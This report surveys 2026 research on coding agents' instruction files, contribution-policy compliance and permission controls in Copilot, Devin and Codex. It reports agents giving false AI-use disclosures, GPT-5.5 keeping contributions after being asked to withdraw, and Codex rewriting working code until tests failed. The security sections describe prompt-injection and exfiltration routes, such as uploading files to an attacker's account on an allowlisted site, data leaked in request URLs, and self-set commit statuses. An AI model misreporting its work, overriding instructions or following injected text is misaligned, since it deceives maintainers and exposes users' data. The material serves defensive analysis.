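Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also tested whether it matters how the guidance reaches the model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. The tasks came from three Python projects: the package manager pdm, a software kit for Firebase, and a compiler called opshin. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three conditions, which produced 288 scored runs:

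- In the "none" condition, the agent had no instruction file.
- In the "always on" condition, the full AGENTS.md was in the model's input from the start.
- In the "selective" condition, the repository contained a set of wiki pages, and a short hint told the agent to consult them.

Khatri removed the original AGENTS.md from the repository in all three conditions so the agent could not find it on its own. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs with no file, 56% with the file always on and 56% with the wiki. Codex passed 59% with no file, 57% with the file always on and 53% with the wiki. The differences were not distinguishable from chance for either agent.

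The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimated by simulation that the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 points would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

Another problem with the comparison between loading methods, which Khatri acknowledges, is that the selective condition changed the content as well as how the agent received it. The wiki matched the AGENTS.md only for opshin. It had about 10 times as many words for pdm and about 18 times as many for Firebase. Khatri argues that this strengthens the finding of no benefit, because the agents had more material and still didn't do better. But a large wiki could also distract an agent and hide a real advantage of reading on demand. A fair test would use the same text in both conditions and split it into pages for the selective one.

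Khatri then examined runs that had failed only a few tests. In one Firebase task, the agent had to refresh a login credential before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In an opshin task, the agent knew the relevant rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that these tasks required better engineering rather than more facts about the project. When Khatri reran two of the near-misses under all three conditions, the instruction file didn't make either one pass.

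Khatri also suggests that earlier papers disagreed because a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. Of the 15 tasks that both agents tried, six were borderline for only one of them. This variation is a good reason to choose tasks separately for each agent, but a less convincing explanation of the disagreement. Khatri describes Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment as a test of Claude agents, but it also covered Codex and Qwen Code.

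### What a useful file contains

An instruction file is most likely to help when it contains information the agent can't easily get elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the Markdown files, example code and documentation folders from the CTXBench repositories and rerunning every agent except Claude Code. With that material gone, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file may help a project with no documentation, but in other projects it mostly repeats what the agent could read in the README.

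General overviews of the codebase seem to add little. Eight of the 12 developer-written files in CTXBench included one, as did nearly all the files that three of the four models generated. Testing instructions can also be expensive. Removing them from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's average cost on CTXBench from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in success.

A specific warning may save an agent time. According to the opshin file, the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent would otherwise learn only by running it. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt without guidance, 2.4 times with the file always loaded and 1.7 times with the wiki. Its average time fell from 2,689 seconds to a little over 2,000. Khatri noticed this pattern after the fact, in only five tasks, and Codex showed no saving.

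*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) describes a more systematic way to find useful content. A program gives an agent invented bug-fix tasks, finds where the current guidance fails, and revises the file before trying again. The refined files helped agents find the relevant code and solve more tasks, according to a summary in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026). This is an exception to the null results above, and it suggests that instruction files often fail to help partly because of what people and setup commands usually write in them.

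The layout of an instruction file appears to matter less than its content. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of instruction files, cites McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) for the finding that agents' adherence to instructions varies little with layout. It also cites an experiment in which prohibitions helped agents, but random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. An improvement after adding rules is therefore not enough to show that those particular rules were good.

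### Conventions, security and larger tasks

The tests used to measure success don't check much of what teams want from these files. If the recipe site's AGENTS.md requires every label to be in a shared language file, an agent could write the Spanish text directly into the menu and still pass a test that checks the menu's wording. A reviewer would then have to ask for the text to be moved.

Mohammadi and colleagues' *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) measured this kind of choice directly. Its tasks involved ten decisions where one form was better, such as storing money as whole cents instead of as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. Agents chose the better form in all 1,125 scored decisions when they had a correct written standard, and in 33% of 1,065 when they had none. They never chose it in the 1,195 decisions where the standard required the worse form and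 the existing code used the better one. The researchers built the tasks around these choices, so ordinary work would show a smaller effect, but the result still supports instruction files much more strongly than the success rates do.

Agents follow instructions less uniformly in real projects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote scripts to check individual instructions against 6,541 agent commits from 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they essentially never followed.

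Gloaguen and colleagues list security and the efficiency of the resulting code as open questions. The experiments also provide little evidence about less common programming languages or large projects, such as the weeks-long work for which Cognition sells Devin Bots. Models are trained on a lot of Python and may already be able to use its common tools without instructions, which would make an instruction file less useful in these tests than in a project with an obscure build system.

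### How projects write and maintain these files

Of the 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in Zarzycki's October 2026 census, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the root. Among the 89 with the most stars, 59.6% did. The median project with such a file had 818 words of instructions. About three-quarters of these projects had rules on code conventions, and nearly as many had rules on building and running the software. These two shares are approximate, because language models sorted the rules by topic and their labels often differed from Zarzycki's own.

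About 16% of the projects' instruction files showed signs of having been generated by a setup command, mostly Claude Code's. Files of this kind did worst on CTXBench, but projects had since edited 82% of them, about the same share as for the other files. The experiments therefore separate model-written from developer-written files more cleanly than real projects do.

Many projects maintain more than one kind of instruction file. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,000 repositories that had already received pull requests from agents. Among the more popular ones with instruction files, 42% had several formats. Of 386 pairs of sections on the same topic, 16% gave guidance that would lead agents to act differently. Some of those differences may be intentional, since half of all the pairs applied to different folders or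 components. Others look like a nuisance. In Dawarich, a location-history app, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different tools for checking JavaScript formatting, so two programmers using different agents could keep reformatting each other's work.

Security appeared in 30% of instruction files and performance in 34%, averaged across the four formats studied. The experiments haven't tested whether adding sections on these topics makes the code safer or faster.

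Estimates of how often instruction files are updated vary with the projects sampled. In the popular repositories Zarzycki studied, 82% of instruction sets had changed since their creation. Shanto and colleagues found that 40% of the 448 files whose histories they examined had only one recorded change. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 74% of instruction files had never changed. It also cites an automated check that flagged references to missing code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 public repositories.

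### When the file is out of date

Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real instructions that had become outdated, using 22 bug-fixing tasks and 732 runs. One was a test command in pyflow, a code-analysis project that had moved its test folder. Agents ran the old command in 78 of the 80 runs where it was still in the instruction file. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests, although the command often appeared to succeed.

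The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. With the outdated test command in the file, Sonnet made roughly two more tool calls per run (about a third more) than with the correct one. It made as many extra calls when the researchers deleted the line, which is good evidence that a correct test command saves work. The researchers detected no extra effort from the other two outdated instructions. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same mistake.

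Unlike an outdated path, which eventually produces an error, an outdated convention in an instruction file may not produce one. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

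Xu and Wu attribute this to models learning to give more weight to instructions than to tool output, which includes any code they open. They addressed it by adding one sentence to the user's global instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the difference. With that sentence, 91% of choices matched the code, the rewrites stopped and every run passed its tests.

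In all 40 projects, the file was the outdated source. But a team that has just adopted a new convention may write it down before converting the old code, and the same sentence would then lead agents to keep using the old convention.

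## Do agents follow contribution guides and project rules?

Coding agents follow a project's rules about how the code should behave much more reliably than its rules about how to contribute, such as adding a changelog entry or disclosing AI use. This is partly because they seldom open the files containing the contribution rules.

### What a contribution guide asks for

A contribution guide usually covers which tests to write and run, how to format commit messages, and which changes to discuss first. Some projects also require contributors to sign a licence agreement or add a sign-off, a line certifying that they have the right to submit the code. The guide for Jinja, a Python library that fills in web page templates, requires tests, updated documentation and an entry in the changelog, which lists the changes in each release.

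Project rules are often scattered. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, found rules on AI use in contribution guides, pull request templates, instruction files and separate policy files. Some were on project websites, where an agent with only a copy of the repository couldn't see them. CI checks enforce some requirements, but many conventions are unwritten and come up only in review. In one example from Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a reviewer told an agent that another function, defined in a file the agent hadn't changed, was more commonly used. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change, which is probably an undercount. There was no robust difference from human pull requests, so people also need reviewers to point them to existing code.

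### Collecting the rules in advance

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, built RepoNorm, a program that collects a project's norms before an agent receives a task. It represents each norm as

n = (r, s, c, e)

where r is the required behaviour, s is the set of files it covers, c is the condition that triggers it and e is any exception. For the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", r is using pytest, s is the tests folder, c is adding a new test, and e is empty.

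RepoNorm uses a language model to extract the stated rules from guides, configuration files and CI workflows, then checks them against the original text. It also looks for norms in the code by proposing a convention and searching for counterexamples. For example, several Jinja functions return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list. RepoNorm first proposed a rule covering every function that reduces a list to one value, but "sum" returns zero and "join" returns empty text, so it narrowed the rule to functions that select an item from the list, such as "first" and "max".

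A final check, which may use the project's Git history, accepts each candidate norm, rejects it or sets it aside for review. The accepted norms go into a folder of Markdown pages arranged by the part of the repository they cover. The agent decides which pages to read.

The researchers tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. Three models attempted each task once with only the repository, once with added documentation from a tool called CodeWiki, and once with RepoNorm's pages. The researchers separately compiled 160 reference norms with automated checks. If a solution to task i passes Pᵢ checks and fails Fᵢ, the norm compliance rate over N tasks is

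NCR = (1/N) × Σ Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Fᵢ)

The table shows this rate for contribution norms, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, inline change notes, style and typing. The last two columns show how often a solution passed the functional tests and every applicable norm check.

| Model | Contribution norms, repository only | With CodeWiki | With RepoNorm | Passed everything, repository only | With RepoNorm |
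|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% | 34.8% | 49.2% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% | 25.6% | 33.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Without help, the models already met 88% to 96% of behavioural norms, such as keeping public interfaces compatible, and RepoNorm changed this little. It improved compliance with contribution norms much more, and these gains were statistically significant for all three models. CodeWiki barely affected compliance with contribution norms, which suggests that agents benefit more from a list of obligations than from a description of the code. With RepoNorm, the models also passed the functional tests six to nine percentage points more often, but this could be due to chance.

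Very few solutions passed everything, partly because about eight norms applied to each task on average. Even so, ordinary tests would miss many of the failures. For example, one of Qwen's solutions passed all 171 functional checks for a Jinja task but left out the required changelog entry.

In a sample of 300 accepted RepoNorm entries, 86% were entirely correct, but the accepted set fully covered only 22% of the reference norms. When an automated reviewer admitted more candidates, full coverage rose to 53% and precision fell to 75%. Agents using RepoNorm also used 34% more tokens while coding and took 25% longer. The experiment covered only one programming language and models from their makers' cheaper lines, with no repeated runs, so the size of the benefit may be quite different for a large project or a stronger model.

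### How often maintainers accept agents' work

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) calculated acceptance rates from 2025 data on projects with at least 100 stars. Maintainers accepted 82.6% of human pull requests, 85.8% of Codex's, 74.6% of Cursor's, 71.3% of Claude Code's, 55.5% of Devin's and 55.0% of Copilot's. The products have changed since then, so these figures are a poor guide to their current quality.

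Agents' pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than bad code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found that the agent had clearly failed in 36%. Another 31% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason. Devin closes inactive pull requests automatically, and inactivity explained 32% of its rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes rejections in which agents had not met legal requirements, such as signing a contributor licence agreement.

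A merged pull request doesn't show that the agent followed the rules, either. Reviewers gave feedback or added their own commits in 15% of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, and in 29 of Copilot's 49. They commonly supplied missing tests, corrected CI settings or enforced project conventions.

### What comparisons with people can show

Agents and people work on different tasks in different projects, so overall merge rates can be misleading. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied changes to files that define servers, networks and permissions. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests that developers submitted under their own or a bot's account but that had traces of an agent in the commits, compared with 78.9% of human pull requests. Within the same repository, however, projects merged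 these agent-assisted pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones. After the researchers removed ordinary bots, 12.3% of the apparently human pull requests had these traces, so a "human" baseline can include a lot of agent work.

Pull requests openly attributed to agents did 8.4 points worse for the same type of change in the same repository. This may be because the code was worse, the tasks were harder or the reviewers were more sceptical. In 2,645 matched pairs, agents and people introduced potentially wasteful configurations at almost the same rate (10.4% and 10.3%), but this comparison covers only one kind of flaw.

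People may also have permission to merge their own work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied five repositories where 41% of agents' pull requests, almost all from Devin, were merged, compared with 80% of human ones. At Airbyte, which makes data-transfer software, 152 of 162 human pull requests were merged, mostly by their authors, although someone other than the author approved only 17. Self-merging explains only part of the gap, because across the five repositories other people approved 53% of human pull requests and 35% of agents' pull requests.

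Pooling data from different agents can also make human involvement appear harmful when it isn't the cause of lower merge rates. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 53.8% of agents' pull requests that credited a co-author and 79.8% of those that didn't. However, Codex supplied 65% of the data, had a high merge rate and seldom credited a co-author. For Devin alone, the merge rate was 33.5 percentage points higher for co-authored pull requests, but that gap almost vanished when pull requests were compared within the same repositories.

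These comparisons can show how projects treat agents' pull requests, but not whether a person would have done the same task better. A fair test of that would require assigning the same issues to agents and people at random.

### Review burden, policies and limits

The maintainers' main complaint is that AI has made pull requests easier to write but not to review. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* quotes GitHub's Ashley Wolf making this point and reports that Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing tool tldraw, closed it to outside pull requests. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Godot to ban AI-generated code contributions and tighten contributor policies*, the developers of the game engine Godot also found reviewing AI submissions demoralizing because they no longer felt they were mentoring future contributors.

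*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", or low-value AI work. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of these pull requests. The pull requests were in 76 of 10,000 popular repositories, and two projects supplied about 42% of them. The true number is probably higher, since many maintainers close such work without labelling it, but some labels may be wrong.

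Most written policies still allow AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 of them and found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code, while 14.9% forbade it. Nearly half required disclosure, and two-thirds expected a person to review, test or understand the work. Three policies show the range:

- Deno, a system for running JavaScript, requires contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request description. It doesn't penalize them for using AI, but rejects work if it suspects undisclosed use.
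- Godot bans autonomous agents and substantial AI-generated code, and requires disclosure of any AI-assisted code. Contributors with three or fewer merged pull requests need permission before submitting a new feature.
- Servo, a browser engine, accepts no content generated by language models.

Projects' rules for crediting AI tools can conflict. RustPython wants an "Assisted-by" line in commit messages and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that many agents add. Apache Kafka accepts "Co-authored-by", while the Requests library makes contributors remove "Co-authored-by" lines that credit an AI. Policies also change quickly. Hora and colleagues quote a disclosure rule from the search engine Meilisearch, but by November 2026 the catalogue Open Source Says No listed Meilisearch as banning AI content in outside contributions.

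GitHub has added controls that don't depend on anyone reading a policy. Since February 2026, projects can turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators. In June, GitHub let maintainers cap how many open pull requests each person without write access may have, with exceptions for trusted contributors (GitHub, 2026). In August, it extended the cap to whole organizations (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

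There is also a reasonable case for accepting agents' work. Projects merged most of Codex's pull requests, and some maintainers use agents themselves. The developers of NetBox, a network management tool, removed their ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for agents to AGENTS.md. A lot depends on who starts the agent. When the recipe site's maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, she has chosen the task and agreed to review the result, but a stranger's agent can leave her reviewing a feature she never wanted. A project can therefore sensibly use agents itself while restricting other people's.

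### Whether agents obey rules about AI

Yang and colleagues gave four agents 106 real issues from 49 repositories with rules on AI contributions. The rules required agents to refuse the work, disclose AI use, run certain checks or hand a step to a person. The researchers tested the agents first with each repository unchanged, then with the relevant rule quoted in AGENTS.md, which the agents load automatically. Separately, when an agent broke a rule in the unchanged repository, the researchers told it which rule it had broken and asked it to correct the work. The ranges below cover the four agents.

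| Rule | Followed unaided | Followed with the rule quoted | Failures corrected after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Hand a step to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs, not counting rules in files that load automatically. Putting policies where agents are more likely to see them would therefore help with disclosure of AI use, but it did little to make agents follow bans. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where the researchers quoted the ban and asked it to withdraw. Some disclosures were false. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenCode with DeepSeek sometimes credited their work to Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI was involved.

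The refusal test was strict. It counted a finished patch and pull request description as a submission, even though a person could still decide not to send them. The user had also asked for a fix, so to pass, the agent had to follow text in the repository over the user's request.

### When a legitimate rule looks like an attack

Following a project's rules can require an agent to put repository text ahead of its user's request, which is also how prompt injection works. The contribution guide for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tells fully autonomous agents not to contribute and to change their memory or configuration so that they avoid the project in future. The guide for DSPy, a library for building programs with language models, tells agents to have their users submit the work instead. These rules are legitimate, and some projects even hide similar notices in their templates.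 But an attacker could also address an agent directly, tell it to ignore its user's request and ask it to change its memory.

Whether a rule comes from a third party depends on whose agent is reading it. The recipe site's contribution guide contains the maintainer's own instructions when her agent reads it, but it is third-party text to an agent that a visitor runs on a copy of the site. The visitor's agent should usually follow the guide anyway, because the visitor wants the maintainer to accept the work.

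An agent could give more weight to a guide that maintainers have merged than to a comment anyone can post. That would help, but a merged guide can still contain instructions the user wouldn't want the agent to follow. A rule to run tests, for instance, requires the agent to execute commands someone else chose.

The agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment followed instructions to add a step much more often than instructions to stop work. This is the opposite of what security calls for, because an agent that wrongly runs a command could cause real damage, while one that wrongly stops leaves a task unfinished. Training agents to follow project text more closely would improve their compliance, but it could also make them easier to hijack. For bans and required human approval, Yang and colleagues recommend controls outside the agent that work even if it never reads the rule, such as a CI check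 that blocks the merge.

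## What is the agent allowed to do?

If a model follows an injected instruction, the damage depends on what the product lets the model do. By default, Devin has broad access, while Copilot's cloud agent and the cloud version of Codex have narrow access. Administrators can restrict Devin's access and expand that of the other two.

### Three conditions for harm

An injected instruction can do serious harm only if the agent reads text from someone it shouldn't trust, can reach something worth taking or changing, and has a way to act or to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a version of this rule for data theft, which requires private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* extends the last condition to any change of state, such as editing a file or record. Meta recommends that an agent meet at most two of the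 three conditions in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections.

Meta's version suits coding agents better, because they are built to make changes. An attacker who can't get data out of the recipe site might still get the agent to weaken the site's login page. A pull request can also leak data, because anyone can read one on a public project. An agent that copied a password into a file there would publish it without contacting any outside address.

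Removing any one condition blocks the attack, but some are harder to remove than others. A coding agent has to read text from strangers to work on public issues, and it has to make changes to fix them. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, argues that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. Restricting it helps prevent data theft but doesn't stop the agent from writing harmful code, so someone still has to review the diff.

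The rule covers only injection, but an agent can also delete the wrong files by mistake. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists errors that compound over several steps as another way for an agent to exceed its intended scope.

Six kinds of limits affect how much harm an agent can do: who can start it, which repositories it can read, where it can write, which secrets it can access, which internet addresses it can reach, and which actions need a person's approval.

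### Copilot's cloud agent

Only people with write access to a repository can start Copilot's cloud agent there. GitHub says the agent never receives comments from people without write access. On the recipe site, the agent wouldn't receive comments from the two people who replied to the visitor's issue, but it would receive the issue itself, which becomes its task when the maintainer assigns it. GitHub filters hidden text out of issues and comments, but the visible text still reaches the model.

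According to GitHub, the agent's token by default covers only the repository where it is running. The agent can't download the organization's private packages or log in to outside systems unless an administrator gives it a credential. Willison describes an attack on a GitHub connector that could read a stranger's public issue, open private repositories and put what it found in a pull request. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the connector from opening the private ones.

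The agent can push to only one branch. If someone mentions it on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, it gets a new branch whose name begins with copilot/. It can't run Git's push command directly, and it has to obey the same branch rules and required checks as a human developer.

Copilot's cloud agent can't mark its own draft pull request as ready for review, and it can't approve or merge pull requests. But Agent Merge, in the Copilot desktop app, can complete a merge if developers allow it.

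The person who asked for a pull request can't approve it either, but this matters only if the project requires approvals. If the recipe site's maintainer works alone and requires none, she can merge the Spanish menu with as little review as she likes.

### Secrets and workflow approval

Copilot can use only the secrets that administrators store for it in the Agents category. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* explains that the agent receives them as environment variables, which are named values that programs in the session can read. Secrets whose names start with COPILOT_MCP_ go only to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that connect the agent to outside services. GitHub masks secret values in the session logs, but the agent's programs still receive the real values.

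GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that organizations can share these secrets across repositories. An owner can make a secret available to every repository, to private ones or to a chosen list. Choosing every repository saves work, but a session on a minor project then has access to a credential that only a major project needs.

The agent can't read the secrets that a project keeps for its CI workflows, but a workflow can use those secrets while running code from the agent's branch, including tests the agent has just edited. The agent might also have changed the workflow itself. The agent's code could therefore use a publishing password that the agent can't read.

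This is why CI workflows don't run on the agent's pull requests until someone with write access approves them. GitHub tells reviewers to check changes to the workflow files especially carefully before approving a run.

Repository administrators can turn this approval off, an option introduced in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub added the option because waiting for a person delays the test results that the agent needs, but it warns that unreviewed code could then write to the repository or access the workflow secrets. Turning off approval can therefore undermine both the single-branch limit and the separation of secrets. Administrators can also turn off the automatic security checks on the agent's code, for speed or to avoid conflicts with other tools.

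Setup steps, the commands a project runs to prepare the agent's machine, use a different token from the agent's own. Developers can set that token's permissions in the setup file, and GitHub advises enterprises to encourage developers to grant the minimum. It also suggests requiring particular teams to approve changes to files that configure Copilot or its MCP servers.

### The Copilot firewall

A firewall, on by default, limits which internet addresses the agent's commands can contact. It always allows the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub. A recommended allowlist adds sources of operating-system packages, container images, libraries, security certificates and web browsers. With these settings, the agent can install a library for the recipe site but can't send a file to an arbitrary address.

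If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request. The warning might alert a reviewer to an attempted leak, but a harmless download could also trigger it.

The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps, and it works only inside the GitHub Actions environment. GitHub says that sophisticated attacks may bypass it and that customers should not consider it a comprehensive security solution.

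An allowlist also limits which sites can receive data, but not which accounts on those sites. Willison reports that the security firm PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general assistant, by having it upload them to an attacker's Anthropic account. The product's allowlist included Anthropic's address. Any permitted site that accepts uploads from the public could pose a similar risk.

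Repository administrators can add addresses to the firewall's allowlist or turn the firewall off. An entry for a domain also allows its subdomains, but an entry for a full web address allows only that path and anything below it. In April 2026, GitHub let organizations set these rules for all their repositories (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*). If an organization doesn't, each repository's administrators choose their own settings.

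### Automations in Copilot

Teams can use automations, which are saved prompts, to run the cloud agent on a schedule or in response to events. Since August 2026, a comment containing specified text can also start one, according to GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026). GitHub's *About Copilot automations* says that automations work only in private repositories and internal ones, which are open to an organization's own staff.

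Automations ignore events caused by people without write access, unless the project turns that restriction off. The restriction depends on who caused the event, and that person may not have written the text the model reads. If a support worker with write access pastes a customer's email into a new issue, the automation will accept the issue, and the model will read the email.

The creator also chooses which tools the automation can use. An automation that can only label issues might mislabel one after reading a malicious email, but it couldn't push code. Each automation can act only in its own repository. Its pull requests are attributed to its creator, so the creator can't approve them. CI workflows on those pull requests still wait for approval by default.

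Anyone with write access to a repository can create an automation, and nobody else, not even the repository's administrators, can see it. It isn't stored with the project's files, so it never appears in a diff. Other people can see the sessions it starts, including the prompt and logs, so an administrator may discover a badly written automation only after it has run.

### Devin's machine and credentials

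Devin's command line and browser run on a virtual machine. Each session starts from a fresh copy of a saved image, so a key that Devin creates during one session disappears when that session ends. Credentials that the customer has saved remain available to later sessions.

Cognition's *Giving Devin Credentials* describes secrets for an organization, a user, a repository, a single session or a Devin Bot. Organization-wide secrets are available in all future sessions, and by default every member can create, edit and delete them. When Devin asks for a password during a session, the form has an option to save it for later sessions. Devin can select that option in advance, so a user who overlooks it might save a password they meant to share for only one session.

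Devin types secrets into web pages or supplies them as environment variables to the commands that need them. It doesn't load every secret into every shell, which reduces accidental exposure. However, Devin decides which command needs which secret, so an injected instruction could lead it to give a secret to the wrong command.

Customers can also store login cookies and the codes used for two-factor authentication, which let Devin pass login checks designed for a person with a phone. Cognition recommends creating separate accounts for Devin and advises against giving it codes for personal accounts. Users can require approval before each use of an organization or personal secret, but this is off by default.

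### Devin's access to GitHub

When a customer connects Devin to GitHub, an administrator chooses whether Devin can access all the organization's repositories or only selected ones. According to Cognition's *Devin GitHub integration*, Devin requires permission to create repositories and to write to code, issues, discussions, pull requests and workflow files. It also requires permission to read GitHub's alerts about security flaws and secrets found in the code, which would be valuable to an attacker.

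These permissions belong to the organization's connection, and everyone who uses Devin through that connection shares them. An employee who can only read a repository on GitHub might therefore be able to have Devin change it.

People can start Devin from its web app, from Slack, or with a comment on an open pull request. A comment starts a session only if its author has write access to the repository and a linked Devin account with the right permissions. Once a session is working on a pull request, Devin responds to comments there automatically. Cognition doesn't list a write-access requirement for those later comments, but it offers a setting, useful for public projects, that forwards a comment only if the commenter has access to the session.

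Cognition recommends branch protection so that all required checks pass "before Devin can merge changes". Customers have to set up this protection themselves, whereas Copilot's cloud agent can't merge at all. Devin can also set commit statuses, which show whether a commit has passed its tests, so a branch rule that accepts a status from any source might let Devin meet the requirement by marking its own commits as passing.

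Who can approve Devin's pull request also depends on whose name it is opened under. Administrators can have Devin open it as the user who asked for the work, and that user then can't approve it because GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If Devin opens it under its own name, that rule doesn't apply to the user. Cognition describes no equivalent of GitHub's rule that the person who gave Copilot a task can't approve the result.

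### Security profiles for Devin

Administrators can restrict Devin with security profiles, which are named sets of limits for an organization, an automation or a single session. Every limit is optional. According to Cognition's *Security Profiles*, a profile can do any of the following:

- limit the machine's network access to an allowlist of addresses;
- limit which MCP servers Devin can use, since by default it can use any that the organization has installed;
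- make Devin's management tools read-only, so that it can't start other sessions or edit stored knowledge;
- let Devin copy repositories but not push branches or open pull requests;
- remove the token that lets Devin use GitHub's other features directly.

Devin's management tools could spread a problem from one session to others. A session that edits stored knowledge can change what later sessions read, and one that starts other sessions can pass its instructions to them. A session's profile also applies to the sessions it starts, so Devin can't get around a restriction by delegating the work.

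A profile can be recommended or mandatory. People with the right permission can replace a recommended profile or opt out of it. They can add limits to a mandatory profile but can't remove any. If a mandatory profile allows the set of addresses M, and a team's own profile allows T, the session can reach only the addresses that are in both:

allowed addresses = M ∩ T

For example, a company that owns the recipe site might have a mandatory profile that allows GitHub and a library registry, while the team's profile allows the library registry and a translation service. Devin could then reach only the registry, plus the addresses it needs to function, such as the proxy for the connected repositories. If Devin requested access to the translation service and the user approved, the request would still fail because the mandatory profile doesn't include that service. If the company's profile were only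 recommended, the user's approval would be enough.

Devin's network policy doesn't control MCP servers, so Devin can reach any MCP server that the profile's MCP list permits, even if the server's address isn't on the network allowlist. Copilot's firewall has a similar gap, so an administrator who blocks every outside website may still leave the agent with an MCP server that can post messages.

A new restriction takes effect in a running session only when the session next wakes or restarts. Customers can also run Devin on their own machines through a service called Outposts. Cognition doesn't enforce the network policy there, even if the profile is mandatory. It passes the list of allowed addresses to the customer, who has to set up the blocking.

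### Codex in the cloud

Codex separates installing software from working on the task. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the sequence:

1. Codex creates a container, an isolated environment for running programs, and copies the repository into it.
2. Setup scripts install what the project needs. They have internet access and can use the project's secrets.
3. Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access.
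4. The agent edits the code and runs commands.
5. The user sees a diff and can open a pull request.

By default, an attacker who writes a malicious issue can steal little beyond the code and has no direct internet route for sending it out. This protection depends on storing passwords as secrets. A password saved as an ordinary environment variable remains available while the agent works, including when the model reads the issue.

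Users can turn on internet access for Codex in each environment. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three settings for which domains Codex can reach, which are an empty allowlist, a preset list for common software downloads, and unrestricted access. The preset has 71 domains, including GitHub and GitLab, where anyone can publish text. Users can also limit Codex to request methods meant for fetching information. This makes uploads harder, but Codex could still send out stolen data by including it in a web address it requests.

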